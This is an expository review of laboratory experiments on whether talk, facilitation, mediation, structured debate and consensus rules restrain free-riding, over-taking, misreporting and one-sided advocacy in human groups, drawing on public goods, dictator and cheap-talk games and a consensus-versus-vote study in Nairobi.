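# Mediated Deliberation and Structured Debate as Checks on Self-Interest in Groups: What Human Experiments Show

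## What counts as self-serving conduct and how experiments measure it

Self-serving conduct is action that benefits the person who takes it but harms the group or people outside it. Examples include a member of a fishing cooperative who quietly lands more than his share and a department head who overstates next year's costs to win a larger budget. Committees, boards, juries and village meetings commonly try to restrain such people by requiring discussion before anyone acts. This discussion, in which members give one another reasons before they decide, is called deliberation. Some groups leave it open. Others appoint a chair to run it, pass each side's claims through a go-between, or have two advocates argue before a judge.

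It is hard to tell from real groups whether deliberation restrains anyone. Groups that choose to deliberate probably differ from groups that don't, and an outside observer rarely knows what a member could have got away with. Since the 1970s, psychologists, economists and political scientists have therefore studied the question in controlled experiments. Participants play a small game for real money. The experimenter sets the payoff for each choice in advance and randomly chooses which groups may talk. Because the payoffs are known, the experimenter can identify the selfish choice and count how often people make it.

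### Four kinds of conduct and the games that measure them

Four kinds of self-serving conduct recur in these experiments: free-riding, taking too much when dividing resources, misreporting private information, and one-sided advocacy. A remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, a promise can help against free-riding but does little to stop a person from lying about what he knows.

**Free-riding** means taking the benefit of a shared good without contributing to it. It arises in social dilemmas, which Agranov, in *Communication in Games*, a survey of laboratory work on talk, defines by two properties: each person earns more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the others do, and yet everyone is better off if all cooperate. The standard laboratory version is the public goods game. Each of *n* players receives an endowment *e* and decides how much of it, *c_i*, to pay into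 a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally, so that every token in it pays *m* tokens to every player, including those who paid in nothing. Player *i* ends up with

payoff = *e* − *c_i* + *m* · (sum of all contributions), with 1/*n* < *m* < 1.

The dilemma arises because a contributed token returns less than a token to its owner (since *m* is below 1) but more than a token to the group as a whole (since *m* is above 1/*n*).

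Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used values that many later experimenters have kept: four players, 20 tokens each, and *m* = 0.4. A contributed token costs its owner 0.6 tokens on balance and earns the group 0.6. If each player either gives everything or keeps everything, the payoffs are these:

| Who contributes 20 tokens | Each contributor gets | Each free-rider gets | Group total |
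|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 32 | – | 128 |
| Three of the four | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| One of the four | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| Nobody | – | 20 | 80 |

Whatever the others do, a player earns 12 more by keeping his tokens than by contributing them. Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy. When every player keeps his tokens, the group ends up in the bottom row. This outcome is the game's only equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only his own strategy.

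Real players do not start by contributing nothing, but without help they drift towards it. Fehr and Gächter had people play ten rounds anonymously, some in fixed groups and some in groups that were randomly reshuffled every round. By the last round, between 53 and 75 percent contributed nothing and the rest gave little. When the same game let players pay to cut one another's earnings, average contributions stayed between 50 and 95 percent of the endowment. So contributions respond to institutions, and there is a lot of free-riding for a good institution to remove.

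**Taking too much in a division** is different because the total is fixed and only the split is undecided. Experimenters measure it with the dictator game, in which one person, or one group acting together, divides a sum of money with a recipient who has no say. A purely selfish dictator keeps everything. In the related ultimatum game, the recipient can reject the offer and leave both with nothing, so a generous offer may only reflect fear of rejection, a motive the dictator game removes.

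The dictator game does not remove every ambiguity, because what counts as generous evidently depends on the options available. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, pooled the existing experiments and reported that letting the dictator take money from the recipient as well as give it made no statistically significant difference. Zhang and Ortmann re-ran the analysis in 2014 and found it robust except on this point. They found that the option to take reduced giving by a statistically and economically significant amount. Giving nothing looks mean when the only alternatives are gifts, but fairly decent when the dictator could have taken money. Amounts given are therefore comparable only between treatments with the same options.

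**Misreporting private information** means giving a false account of something that only the speaker knows and that others need for their decision. The basic task for measuring it is the sender-receiver game. Minozzi and Woon (2025) ran a typical version in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*. The computer draws a whole number between −100 and 100 and shows it only to the sender. The sender writes a message to the receiver, who then picks a number. The receiver earns 320 points minus the distance between that pick and the true number. The sender earns 320 points minus the distance between the pick and a target, which is 40 above the true number in some rounds and 80 above it in others. Suppose the true number is 10 and the sender's target is 50. If the sender says "10" and the receiver believes it, the receiver earns 320 and the sender 280. If the sender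 says "50" and the receiver believes it, the receiver earns 280 and the sender 320.

Receivers know all this, so a theory that assumes selfish players predicts that they will discount heavily. With a gap of 80, they should learn nothing from any message and always pick 0, the middle of the range. With a gap of 40, they should learn at most whether the number lies below −80. The receivers among Minozzi and Woon's 74 participants learned more than that. Their picks correlated with the true number at 0.47 when senders could only choose a number on a slider, and at 0.64 when senders could write freely. People in these games exaggerate, but they also reveal more than a selfish player should, which the literature calls overcommunication.

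Overcommunication may reflect strategy rather than honesty. In *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) compared senders' reports with their beliefs about their opponents, and found that the vast majority of truthful reports in the strategic setting were best replies to those beliefs. A sender who expects the receiver to discount every claim may do well enough by telling the truth. The share of true reports in an experiment is therefore an upper limit on the share motivated by honesty, which may be much lower. The same caution applies to committee experiments, in which each member holds a private signal about which of two options is better and the group then votes.

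**One-sided advocacy** can mislead with only true evidence, because the advocate picks which of it to show. Experimenters study it with disclosure games, in which the sender's messages are verifiable. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) separated two ways of misleading people in such a game: concealment, which is showing less than one could, and selection, which is filling the available space with the most favourable items from a larger pool. An advocate with ten findings and time for three can present three, and so conceal nothing in this sense, but still mislead badly by choosing the most favourable ones.

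Selection is harder for a listener to correct for than concealment. She can treat silence as bad news, but to allow for selection she has to ask how large the pool was and how good the best three of ten would look even for a weak case. Farina and colleagues found that selection was often the larger distortion, and that receivers came away too optimistic. Some senders were reluctant to deceive and revealed more than theory predicts, much as in the sender-receiver game. Penczynski, Koch and Zhang, in *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, report that buyers allowed for sellers' selective reporting, though not fully. An experiment on advocacy therefore has to measure both what the advocate shows and how far the listener's judgement ends up from the truth.

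### Why talk should change nothing, in theory

In most of these experiments the talk is cheap talk. Messages cost nothing to send, bind nobody and cannot be verified, and they leave the players' options and payoffs exactly as they were. (Evidence in a disclosure game is not cheap talk, since the listener can check it.)

Before deciding in the public goods game above, a player might promise to contribute all 20 tokens if the others do. If they believe him and contribute, he earns 32 by keeping his word and 44 by breaking it. If they don't believe him and keep their tokens, he earns 8 by contributing and 20 by not contributing. The promise doesn't change these payoffs, so a purely selfish player free-rides after making it. The others can work this out, so they learn nothing from the promise about what he will do. Theorists call an outcome in which players ignore all messages a babbling equilibrium.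 Every game with cheap talk has one, and in a one-shot dilemma among selfish players, nobody contributes in this or any other equilibrium.

Repeating the game does not make selfish players keep the promise if everyone knows which round is last. They will free-ride in the last round whatever has happened before, so cooperating in the second-to-last round earns no reward, and they will free-ride then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

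The prediction is specific to dilemmas. In other games, cheap talk is useful even to selfish people. Suppose two players prefer different meeting places but would both rather meet than miss each other. A player who believes the other is going to the theatre gains by going too, so the speaker has a reason to tell the truth and the listener has a reason to act on the message. In one experiment of this kind that Agranov describes, pairs who could not talk coordinated in 48 percent of cases. The rate was 95 percent when one player could announce an intention, but only 55 percent when both could, presumably because two announcements can clash. The choice of who may speak can therefore matter as much as allowing communication at all, which is one reason to design protocols carefully.

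Experiments on social dilemmas fairly consistently find that people contribute more after talking, contrary to the baseline prediction of no effect. Some participants must therefore care about something besides their own earnings. They may dislike breaking a promise, be glad to contribute as long as others do, or have come to like the people they talked to. Researchers cannot tell these motives apart from a rise in contributions alone, and the motives have different implications for design. Promise-keeping requires people to talk about the decision, but they might come to like each other by talking about anything.

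### Facilitators, mediators and judges

A structured protocol replaces open talk with fixed rules on who speaks, when, to whom and in what role, and on how the group then decides. These include the decision rule, which sets the share of members who must agree before the group acts, such as a majority or all of them. Many protocols also bring in a third party, but the terms used for third parties can be confusing.

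A *facilitator* is a person or program that runs a discussion but does not decide its outcome. The facilitator invites quiet members to speak, stops interruptions and may sum up what people have said. The members hear one another throughout.

In game theory, a *mediator* receives confidential messages from the parties and recommends an outcome that nobody is forced to accept. Suppose a buyer and a seller each privately tell the mediator the worst price they would accept. If the buyer's limit is at least as high as the seller's, the mediator proposes a price between the two; if not, she reports that no deal is available. Neither party learns the other's limit. The mediator is useful because she controls what each side finds out, and the two never have to meet.

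Everyday English uses "mediated" for both facilitation and mediation in the strict sense. A divorce or labour mediator may do both, facilitating when chairing a joint session and mediating when carrying offers between two rooms. A facilitator can change what people are willing to say in front of each other, while a confidential mediator can change how much they risk by telling the truth. Because the two work differently, evidence that one works is not evidence that the other does, even when both are called "mediated deliberation".

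In a *structured debate*, advocates assigned to opposite sides argue before a third party, the judge, whose ruling decides the outcome. Each advocate is supposed to present only the points that help his side, in the hope that the opponent will supply what he leaves out. The relevant measure is therefore how often the judge gets the answer right, rather than how balanced the speeches are.

### Comparing structured talk with plain talk

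To measure the effect of talk, an experimenter compares treatments that are identical except for the talk. Testing a structured protocol requires three treatments: silence, plain talk and structured talk. Suppose, to take invented figures, that silent groups contribute 30 percent of their endowment, groups that simply talk contribute 50 percent, and groups that talk for the same length of time with a trained facilitator contribute 52 percent. Talking alone accounts for 20 of the 22 percentage points between the silent and facilitated groups, and the facilitator adds 2. Without the plain-talk groups, the experimenter could mistakenly attribute all 22 points to the facilitator. All three treatments should also have the same time limit, medium and decision rule, or the difference between plain and structured talk will mix the effect of the structure with other effects.

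*Intragroup communication in social dilemmas* (Hoenow and Pourviseh, 2024) shows why it is useful to include a middle arm between no communication and discussion of the game. The study ran a one-shot public goods game with 216 villagers in northern Namibia, in groups of four. Each person had 10 coins, and the experimenters doubled the pot and split it equally, so *m* was 0.5. A third of the participants did not talk. Another third discussed farming with their group before hearing anything about the game. The rest learned the rules first and could then discuss what to do. Contributions were private in all three conditions.

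The silent groups contributed 3.31 coins on average, the groups that had talked about farming 4.14, and the groups that had talked about the game 5.46. The result for the farming groups suggests that 0.83 of the 2.15-coin gain from silence to talk about the game, or 39 percent, came from having a conversation at all rather than from agreements and arguments about the dilemma. That share is uncertain because the gap between silence and farming talk was not significant at the 5 percent level in a simple comparison and reached significance in only some of the fuller statistical models. Earlier experiments with unrelated talk had also given mixed results. The gap between farming talk and talk about the game was significant.

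Hoenow and Pourviseh tested the content of talk, not its structure, but the same logic applies to structure. Results from the dictator game call for similar caution. Dictators give more when the recipient can send them a message, and Agranov cites an experiment in which this held even though participants in a different experiment had written the messages. Those dictators gave more without exchanging reasons with the person affected. An experiment that tested only a full deliberative procedure would not have shown that a message written by someone else can produce part of the effect.

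### Reading the numbers

Experimenters report effects in several units, and the choice of unit can make the same result look modest or dramatic. For example, the rise from 3.31 to 5.46 coins out of 10 is a rise from about 33 to 55 percent of the endowment. This is an increase of 21.5 percentage points, or 65 percent relative to the silent groups. Percentage points are usually the safer unit because even a small change can look large in relative terms when the starting level is low.

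Researchers usually compare results from games with different scales using the effect size *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around their average. If silent groups contribute 8 tokens on average and talking groups 10, and individual contributions have a standard deviation of 5 tokens, then *d* is 2/5, or 0.4. By a common but rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The same two-token gain yields a larger *d* among people who behave alike than among people who differ a lot, so values of *d* from very different populations may not be comparable.

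The number of participants can also be misleading. When people talk in groups of four, their later choices are no longer independent, so a condition with 72 people has only 18 separate conversations. Careful analysts treat the group as the unit of analysis or correct for the grouping, as Hoenow and Pourviseh did in their regressions. Analysts who do neither will overstate their certainty.

Self-serving conduct is something people do, but many studies of deliberation measure what participants say afterwards about the issue, the other members or their own intentions. What people say can differ from what they do. In the Namibian villages, discussing the game raised contributions by about two thirds, yet it hardly changed what people expected their group to contribute. It also did not significantly change how much they said they trusted the others, so a questionnaire on trust would have missed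 the effect. Discussion did improve understanding of the rules, with 90 percent answering both test questions correctly, against 74 percent in the silent groups. But better understanding cannot explain the extra contributions, since in every condition the people who got the questions wrong contributed more.

The opposite error is to mistake a good appearance for good conduct. In the *Honest Lies* experiment, participants were paid for accurately predicting die rolls, and they reported the rolls themselves with nobody checking. They cheated in the reports but mostly passed up the chance to earn more by slanting their predictions as well. About 95 percent were willing to give up money to appear honest, while only 44 percent showed a preference for being honest. Discussion in front of others gives people a strong reason to look cooperative, so what they say there is weak evidence of what they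 will do with the money in private.

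## Letting the group talk before its members act

The simplest protocol for restraining free-riders lets members talk to each other before they act. Nobody chairs the conversation or enforces any agreement, and each member then decides in private. Facilitators, mediators and formal debates cost more to run, so they are worth having only if they do better than plain talk, which already works well in social dilemmas.

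### The average effect and its spread

Researchers have known since the late 1950s that people cooperate more after communicating. Sally (1995) pooled 35 years of experiments and found a substantial gain. In *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Balliet (2010) pooled 45 effect sizes and found that communication raised cooperation by *d* = 1.01. The effect was larger for face-to-face discussion (1.21) than for written messages (0.46). In *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015) report, citing Sally and Balliet, that the cooperation rate rises by an average of 40 percentage points when people can meet and talk.

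Newer evidence has cut the estimate by about half. Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024), in *Institutions and Cooperation*, collected six decades of experiments on public goods games and prisoner's dilemmas (social dilemmas in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect). In the *Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation*, they estimate the effect of communication at *d* = 0.46, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.59, based on 191 comparisons in 76 studies. Communication did about as well as rewards for cooperators (0.46) and somewhat less well than punishment (0.60).

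The figure may be lower because a larger share of the messages in the newer collection were typed. It matches Balliet's estimate for written messages, but the two collections probably differ in other ways as well.

The effect of talk also varies widely around the average. Jin and colleagues' 95 percent prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new setting should fall, runs from −0.69 to 1.62. If the effects follow a bell curve, talk would reduce cooperation in roughly one new setting in five. These figures measure only cooperation among the players, who may use the same conversation to collude against outsiders.

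Part of this variation depends on how sharply the members' interests conflict. Researchers measure this with the *K* index, which for a prisoner's dilemma is

*K* = (*R* − *P*) / (*T* − *S*),

where *R* is the payoff when both cooperate, *P* the payoff when both defect, *T* the payoff for defecting against a cooperator and *S* the payoff for cooperating against a defector. A low *K* means that people gain little from cooperating together compared with what is at stake between exploiting and being exploited. The version for larger groups works the same way. In the four-player public goods game from the previous section, everyone gets 32 if all contribute and 20 if nobody does, while the highest and lowest possible payoffs are 44 and 8, so *K* is 12/36, or 0.33.

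Jin and colleagues found that the effect of talk fell by about 0.1 for every 0.1 rise in *K*, so talk helped more where the conflict was sharper. Balliet found a stronger effect in larger groups. Larger groups also cooperated less in the experiments that varied group size directly, although Jin and colleagues' comparison across studies did not confirm this. Talk may have more room to raise cooperation where people would otherwise free-ride.

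### Talking about something else

At least four explanations could account for the gain:

- **Promises.** Members say they will cooperate and dislike breaking their word.
- **Group identity.** Members start to feel that they belong together and care more about what the group earns.
- **Shared norms.** The conversation settles what a decent member ought to contribute.
- **Type recognition.** Many people are conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they expect others to do so. Talking lets them judge whether they have met another cooperator.

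Pavitt (2018), in *The Path to Cooperative Action during Group Social Dilemmas*, describes communication as interacting with group identity, norms and trust, so more than one of these explanations may be correct.

Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee (1977), in *Behavior, communication, and assumptions about other people's behavior in a commons dilemma*, tested whether the talk has to concern the dilemma by having some groups discuss an irrelevant topic, estimating the proportions of a US state's population at various income levels. According to He and colleagues, 35 percent of people cooperated after this irrelevant talk, compared with 27 percent after no talk. Hoenow and Pourviseh count this as no effect, and report that only groups allowed to discuss the dilemma itself cooperated more. In 1996, Bouas and Komorita tried to create a group identity by having participants reach consensus on a topic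 that mattered to them, and also found no increase in cooperation.

Other results give more support to group identity as an explanation. Kurzban found in 2001 that computer messages unrelated to the game raised cooperation, and Namibian villagers in Hoenow and Pourviseh's study contributed somewhat more after chatting about farming. In the villages, talking about either farming or the game helped mainly in groups whose members were not already close, apparently because friends and relatives needed it less.

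Assigning people an irrelevant topic is a crude control because it prevents more than promises. He and colleagues point out that people who must talk about income statistics can't discuss fairness or mention the studies or hobbies from which a partner might guess at their character. Hoenow and Pourviseh add that participants in the earlier experiments already knew about the game when the experimenters forbade them to mention it, which could have side effects. They avoided this problem in Namibia by holding the farming talk before explaining the game. Group identity probably contributes to the gain, especially among people who barely know each other, but these experiments give little reason to think it accounts for most of it.

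### Promises and the search for a cooperator

He and colleagues tried to measure several of these mechanisms in one experiment. They paired students in Amsterdam for a prisoner's dilemma that they played only once. Two cooperators got 8 each and two defectors 4 each. A defector who met a cooperator got 12 and left the other with nothing, so defecting paid 4 more whatever the partner did. The treatments differed in how and when the partners met:

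- *Baseline:* they made their choices first and then met for ten seconds in silence.
- *Silent:* they met for ten seconds in silence and then chose.
- *Restricted:* they talked face to face for two minutes and then chose, but could say nothing that either choice would turn into a lie. This ruled out "I will cooperate".
- *Unrestricted:* they talked for two minutes about anything they liked and then chose.

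Participants in the Baseline knew they would meet their partner afterwards, so they had as much reason to worry about their reputation as participants in the Silent treatment. He and colleagues dropped pairs who broke the rules or were friends, which left 276 participants.

| Treatment | People who cooperated | Average stated chance that the partner would cooperate | Pairs with one cooperator and one defector |
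|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 21% | 38% | 36% |
| Silent | 24% | 37% | 32% |
| Restricted | 43% | 55% | 42% |
| Unrestricted | 77% | 70% | 19% |

Seeing the partner made no significant difference to cooperation. Bohnet and Frey had found in 1999 that participants cooperated more when they silently identified each other, but their anonymous participants never met, and He and colleagues think reputation explains the earlier result. Talk without promises raised the Silent rate by 19 percentage points, and allowing promises added another 34. The total gain of 56 points over the Baseline corresponds to a *d* of about 1.35, slightly above Balliet's average for face-to-face discussion.

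He and colleagues used participants' beliefs about their partners to divide the 56 points between type recognition and commitment. They plotted how often people cooperated at each level of belief. In every treatment, almost nobody cooperated if they thought their partner was very unlikely to, and almost everybody did if they were very confident their partner would, which is how conditional cooperators should behave.

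Anything that changes only what people expect of their partners moves them along this curve. A promise that binds the person who made it should raise the curve, because that person becomes more likely to cooperate whatever they expect of their partner. The curves for the three treatments without promises nearly coincided, and the Unrestricted curve lay above them.

He and colleagues then looked up, for each person in the Unrestricted treatment, how often people with the same belief had cooperated when nobody could promise. The average was 62.4 percent, while the actual cooperation rate in the Unrestricted treatment was 77 percent. They attributed the 14.6-point difference, or 26 percent of the gain, to commitment and the other 41.4 points, or 74 percent, to type recognition.

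Promises still matter. Of the 41 points credited to type recognition, 22 already appeared in the Restricted treatment. The other 19 appeared only when people could make promises, presumably because a promise reassures the listener as well as committing the speaker. A designer who banned promises from this conversation would lose both the reassurance and the commitment, 34 points in all.

Promises were also good evidence of what a partner would do. Of the 74 people in the Unrestricted treatment, 61 made a promise, and 54 of them cooperated, compared with only 3 of the 13 who made no promise. In that treatment, participants rated partners who cooperated as 37 points more likely to cooperate than partners who defected. The difference was 16 points when participants could talk but not promise, and 2 points after a silent meeting.

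The last column of the table shows the share of pairs in which a defector took advantage of a cooperator. Talk without promises raised cooperation but did not reduce this share. It was 15 of 36 pairs, compared with 12 of 37 after a silent meeting, a difference that could easily be chance. When people could make promises, the share fell to 7 of 37 pairs.

The 74 percent figure is less reliable than the cooperation rates because it depends on participants' reported beliefs. He and colleagues did not pay participants for accuracy, and in the treatments with talk they asked about beliefs after participants had chosen. A defector may have called his partner untrustworthy to excuse his own choice, and a cooperator may have assumed that her partner was like her. Either habit would inflate the share credited to type recognition. But the beliefs did help to predict what partners did, so these habits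 can't be the whole explanation.

A similar doubt applies to the high rate of kept promises, since people who intend to cooperate may be more willing to promise. Ismayilov and Potters tested this in 2014 with a trust game, in which one player risks money in the hope that another will return some of it. They delivered some written promises and withheld others. People tended to keep their promises even when they knew that nobody had received them. But people who had exchanged only irrelevant messages were about as trustworthy, so Ismayilov and Potters concluded that promises reflect trustworthiness rather than cause it. In Amsterdam, however, the experimenters decided who could promise, so the 34-point difference is hard to explain by character alone.

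Type recognition cannot explain why the Namibian villagers cooperated, because discussing the game hardly changed what they expected from one another. Hoenow and Pourviseh suggest that the villagers felt obliged to keep their agreement. The villagers probably learned less from talking than the students did because they already knew each other, while the students were mostly strangers with a lot to learn in two minutes. The Namibian result is therefore probably a better guide to a standing committee, and the Amsterdam result to a panel of people meeting for the first time.

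### One speaker and many listeners

*Leading by Words* (Koukoumelis, Levati and Weisser, 2009) tested whether talk helps only when members can exchange promises or size each other up, by letting just one member communicate. Groups of four students in Jena played a public goods game for ten rounds, with 25 tokens each per round and a return of 0.4 per contributed token. In some groups, one randomly chosen member could type a message to the others before every round; in others, only before the first. The remaining groups could not communicate. There were 18 groups of each kind, and senders could not reveal their identity.

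Silent groups contributed 57 percent of their tokens at the start and 19 percent at the end. Groups that received a single message started at 90 percent and still contributed 83 percent in the ninth round. Groups with a message before every round went from 90 to 85 percent, and the two message treatments did not differ significantly. In each message treatment, 10 of the 18 groups contributed all their tokens in every one of the first nine rounds.

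A selfish player might contribute in early rounds to keep the others contributing, so Koukoumelis and colleagues also ran a version with a single round. A message raised contributions from 6.9 to 14.6 tokens out of 25. This comparison is less precise because each treatment had only 32 participants in eight groups. The main test also treated members of the same group as independent, even though they had read the same message. Koukoumelis and colleagues report that the result was qualitatively the same when they used group averages.

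Senders could have promised to contribute, but hardly any did. Most proposed a specific contribution and stressed that everyone should make it. Many also worked out what each member would earn. Among groups that received only one message, every group that contributed fully for nine rounds had read one that combined a call for full contribution, an appeal for everyone to conform and a calculation of the payoffs. The experimenters did not assign these arguments at random, so more persuasive senders may explain both the arguments and the result. Even so, a group can evidently cooperate without mutual promises or a chance for listeners to judge one another. A shared norm fits these results better. Koukoumelis and colleagues also suggest that the message helps members coordinate, because conditional cooperators who have all read the same proposal can expect the others to follow it.

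Jin and colleagues' comparison across studies gives less reason to rely on one speaker. Two-way communication was associated with significantly more cooperation than one-way communication, which did not differ significantly from no communication. The studies also differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't overturn the randomised result from Jena. But it does suggest that the Jena groups were unusually responsive, perhaps because the best plan was so easy to state.

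Whether the speaker belongs to the group may also matter. In a 2003 study by Brosig, Weimann and Ockenfels, participants could follow a discussion among outsiders but not join in. Koukoumelis and colleagues take that study as evidence that outsiders' talk is a poor way to raise cooperation, and suggest that their own senders succeeded because, as group members, they stood to gain or lose with everyone else.

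Words from outside the group can sometimes help, however. *On Getting People To Cooperate When Facing A Social Dilemma* (Dawes, Shaklee and Talarowski, 1976) sums up its result in its subtitle, "Moralizing Helps".

### One conversation or many

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) studied how talking affects groups whose members face the same temptation repeatedly. Participants shared a common-pool resource. As with a fishery or a grazing range, whatever one person took was no longer available to the others, so the self-serving choice was to take too much rather than to contribute too little. The researchers compared four arrangements: one chance to talk, repeated chances to talk, repeated chances to sanction one another without talking, and one chance to talk followed by repeated chances to sanction.

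They argued that people who share a resource often make credible commitments on their own, contrary to the view, which goes back to Hobbes, that commitments are worthless unless an outside authority enforces them. Koukoumelis and colleagues also cite the experiments as showing that cooperation declined when the experimenters limited opportunities to talk. Frohlich and Oppenheimer reported a similar decline in 1998.

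In Jena, however, one message at the start did as well as ten. Balliet's meta-analysis also showed no statistically significant difference between communication before a repeated dilemma and communication during it. Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. In the public goods game, the best plan for the group is for everyone to contribute everything in every round, which can be said in one sentence. Users of a fishery have to agree on how much each of them may catch, and they may need to revise that amount once they see the results, which would take more than one meeting.

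Repeated talk also gives members a chance to respond when someone breaks the agreement, but they may not use it well. In one of the Jena groups, the sender threatened to retaliate against free-riding, and contributions held up until the last round. A sender in another group unsuccessfully appealed to fairness after low contributions. The worst case was a sender who gave less in the first round than he had asked of the others. His group recovered and contributed fully for three rounds, but contributions fell sharply after he tried to free-ride again.

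Members can also respond with sanctions. Combining sanctions with talk is appealing because members can agree on what counts as a breach and then penalize it. Jin and colleagues found that punishment worked better when the same people interacted repeatedly and so could learn to expect it. A group that can meet only once but can observe what its members do afterwards may therefore want some way to impose penalties.

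Cooperation can continue for a while when only the talk stops. The Jena groups that received a single message kept up high contributions for eight more rounds. Contributions then dropped in the final round, both in these groups and in those that had received a message every time. This is what one would expect if some members had been contributing only to keep the others contributing. Designers therefore have most reason to monitor the last decision before a group dissolves.

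### Medium, timing and public promises

Face-to-face meetings are the safest choice of medium. In Balliet's meta-analysis, communication had a larger effect on cooperation when it was face to face (an effect size of 1.21) than when it was written (0.46). That gap comes from comparing different experiments, but Hoenow and Pourviseh also conclude, from direct comparisons of written messages, phone calls, video calls and meetings in person, that richer media raise cooperation more. Tone of voice and facial expression may help people judge sincerity.

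But typed messages worked very well in Jena, perhaps because the experimenters had appointed a speaker. Rocco found in 1998 that when groups met in person, the first member to advocate a plan gained the status of a leader, whereas groups using a mailing list had trouble reaching effective agreements. An online group could try to make up for this by asking one member to propose a contribution and explain what everyone would earn from it. The benefit of a speaker is only a reasonable guess, since no experimenter cited here has compared an appointed speaker with open online discussion.

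People should be able to use their own words, whatever the medium. In a 1997 public goods experiment, Wilson and Sell let participants communicate only by announcing how many tokens they intended to give. These groups contributed less than groups that could not communicate at all. Two other teams tried stated intentions without discussion and found no benefit. In other games, Charness and Dufwenberg found that communication had much weaker effects when they restricted what people could write. Cason and Mui found that free-form messages were essential for getting two players to challenge a leader together and so protect the victim he would otherwise exploit. Replacing a meeting with a form that asks only for each member's intended contribution may therefore be worse than allowing no communication.

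The best time to talk is after members understand the decision and before they make it. Talk at that point raised contributions most in Namibia. The conversation can be short. Two minutes were enough for the pairs in Amsterdam, and the senders in Jena had at most four minutes to write. Larger groups with more complicated choices will presumably need longer.

It is harder to say whether members should make their promises in front of everyone, because none of these experimenters tested the effect of an audience by randomly assigning people to pledge publicly or privately. Listeners who hear a promise may become more willing to cooperate, and the Amsterdam results suggest that this matters a good deal among strangers. Speakers may also be more reluctant to break a promise that others have heard, but the evidence for this is weaker. People in the trust game tended to keep their promises even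 when they knew nobody had received them, and the Namibian villagers contributed more after discussion even though nobody in the group could see what each person gave. The stronger argument for open pledges is therefore that the other members learn what to expect.

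## Requiring reasons and agreement instead of a vote

In most experiments on free-riding, members talk and then each acts alone. Many groups instead have to make a joint decision, such as how much of a budget a committee should keep for its members' own departments, or how much of its profit a family firm should give to charity. Such a group can vote immediately, or it can ask members to give reasons and keep talking until everyone agrees.

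Requiring reasons and agreement might restrain selfish members in two ways. A person can vote for his own interest without explaining why, but wanting the money is a weak argument to offer in a discussion. And when everybody has to agree, a selfish majority cannot outvote the rest. But both requirements can also have the opposite effect. Doerrenberg and Feldhaus (2023), in *How Does Group-Decision Making Affect Subsequent Individual Behavior?*, point out that being in a group can encourage selfishness as well as check it, because once one member has argued for taking the money, the others may find it more acceptable. Requiring everybody to agree also lets a selfish member block a decision.

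### Vote against consensus in Nairobi

In *Participation Improves Collective Decisions (When It Involves Deliberation)*, Grillos (2021) directly compared reasoned consensus with a vote alone. She ran the experiment with 570 people, in teams of five, at a Nairobi laboratory that recruits mainly from the low-income settlement of Kibera. Each team had ten minutes to earn money at one of three computer tasks: counting how often a letter appears in a string, moving a slider to a target number, or tapping the side of the screen that an arrow's direction and colour indicate. Each point added 5 Kenyan shillings, about 5 US cents, to a team fund that the members split equally.

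Participants had first practised all three tasks for individual pay, so Grillos could work out which task would earn each team the most. The members then met face to face and introduced themselves, and the team got its task in one of three ways:

- *Assignment* (42 teams): a computer picked the task at random.
- *Majority vote* (36 teams): a facilitator explained the choice and told members to vote straight away, without encouraging any discussion.
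- *Consensus* (36 teams): each member named a preferred task and gave a reason. The team talked until it believed it agreed, then checked with a vote. If anyone dissented, the talking resumed.

Half of the teams that made a choice voted by secret ballot and half by show of hands. Grillos found no significant difference between the two and pooled them.

| | Assignment | Majority vote | Consensus |
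|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that got their most profitable task | about 30% | 39% | 67% |
| Tasks completed per member | about 45 | about 46 | about 50 |
| Members who got the task they first preferred | about 33% | 51% | 48% |
| Members who later switched their preference to the team's task | under 20% | under 20% | about 31% |

Members of consensus teams earned 11 percent more for their team than members of assigned teams and 9 percent more than members of voting teams. Both differences are significant (*p* = 0.02 for the second). Voting did not do significantly better than the random draw. The gap between consensus and voting teams was widest when members' initial preferences favored a task other than the best one. Of these teams, 9 of 15 consensus teams found the best task, compared with 4 of 18 voting teams.

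Members also liked the slower consensus procedure better. In the consensus teams, 85 percent said they completely agreed with the choice, compared with fewer than 60 percent in the voting teams, even though slightly more people in the voting teams got their first preference.

### Restraint or pooled knowledge

The extra earnings came from choosing a better task rather than working harder. Once Grillos controlled for how well each member had done at the chosen task during practice, consensus had no significant effect on output. She estimates that any effect on effort across the whole sample was smaller than 0.26 standard deviations.

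Members had little reason to be selfish when choosing a task, because they split the fund equally and the most profitable task paid each of them the most. Someone who held out for a less profitable task he enjoyed would reduce his own earnings along with everyone else's. Members had more reason to be selfish during the ten minutes of work, when they could free-ride by reading a short story or doing puzzles while the others worked. A member who earned 5 shillings for the fund got back only 1. Consensus did not measurably reduce this free-riding.

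Pooled knowledge is a simpler explanation for the better choices. Members did not know how good their teammates were, and they judged even their own rank poorly. Fewer than 30 percent could guess their rank on a given task to within one place, compared with 20 percent expected from random guessing. Discussion lets people share what they know, and most of the reasons members gave were about how easy a task was.

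Grillos thinks that some teams also began choosing by what would earn the most rather than by what members liked. In nine teams, discussion overturned an initial preference for a worse task, and in more than half of those the facilitator recorded that members had argued mainly from the good of the group. This hints at restraint of self-interest, but nine teams is a small sample, and people can argue for the good of the group when it coincides with their own.

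The result on effort is weak evidence that consensus fails to restrain free-riders, because there were hardly any. Only about 2 percent of participants contributed nothing, and in a public goods game afterwards more than 70 percent gave at least half of their endowment. People who came to favor the team's task did complete 3.2 more tasks than their practice scores would suggest, or 6.9 percent of the average. But that difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests Grillos ran, and people who are easily persuaded may simply be more willing to work.

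The design also can't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of requiring agreement, because consensus teams had both and voting teams had neither. A team that talked for five minutes and then took a majority vote might have chosen as well as the consensus teams did.

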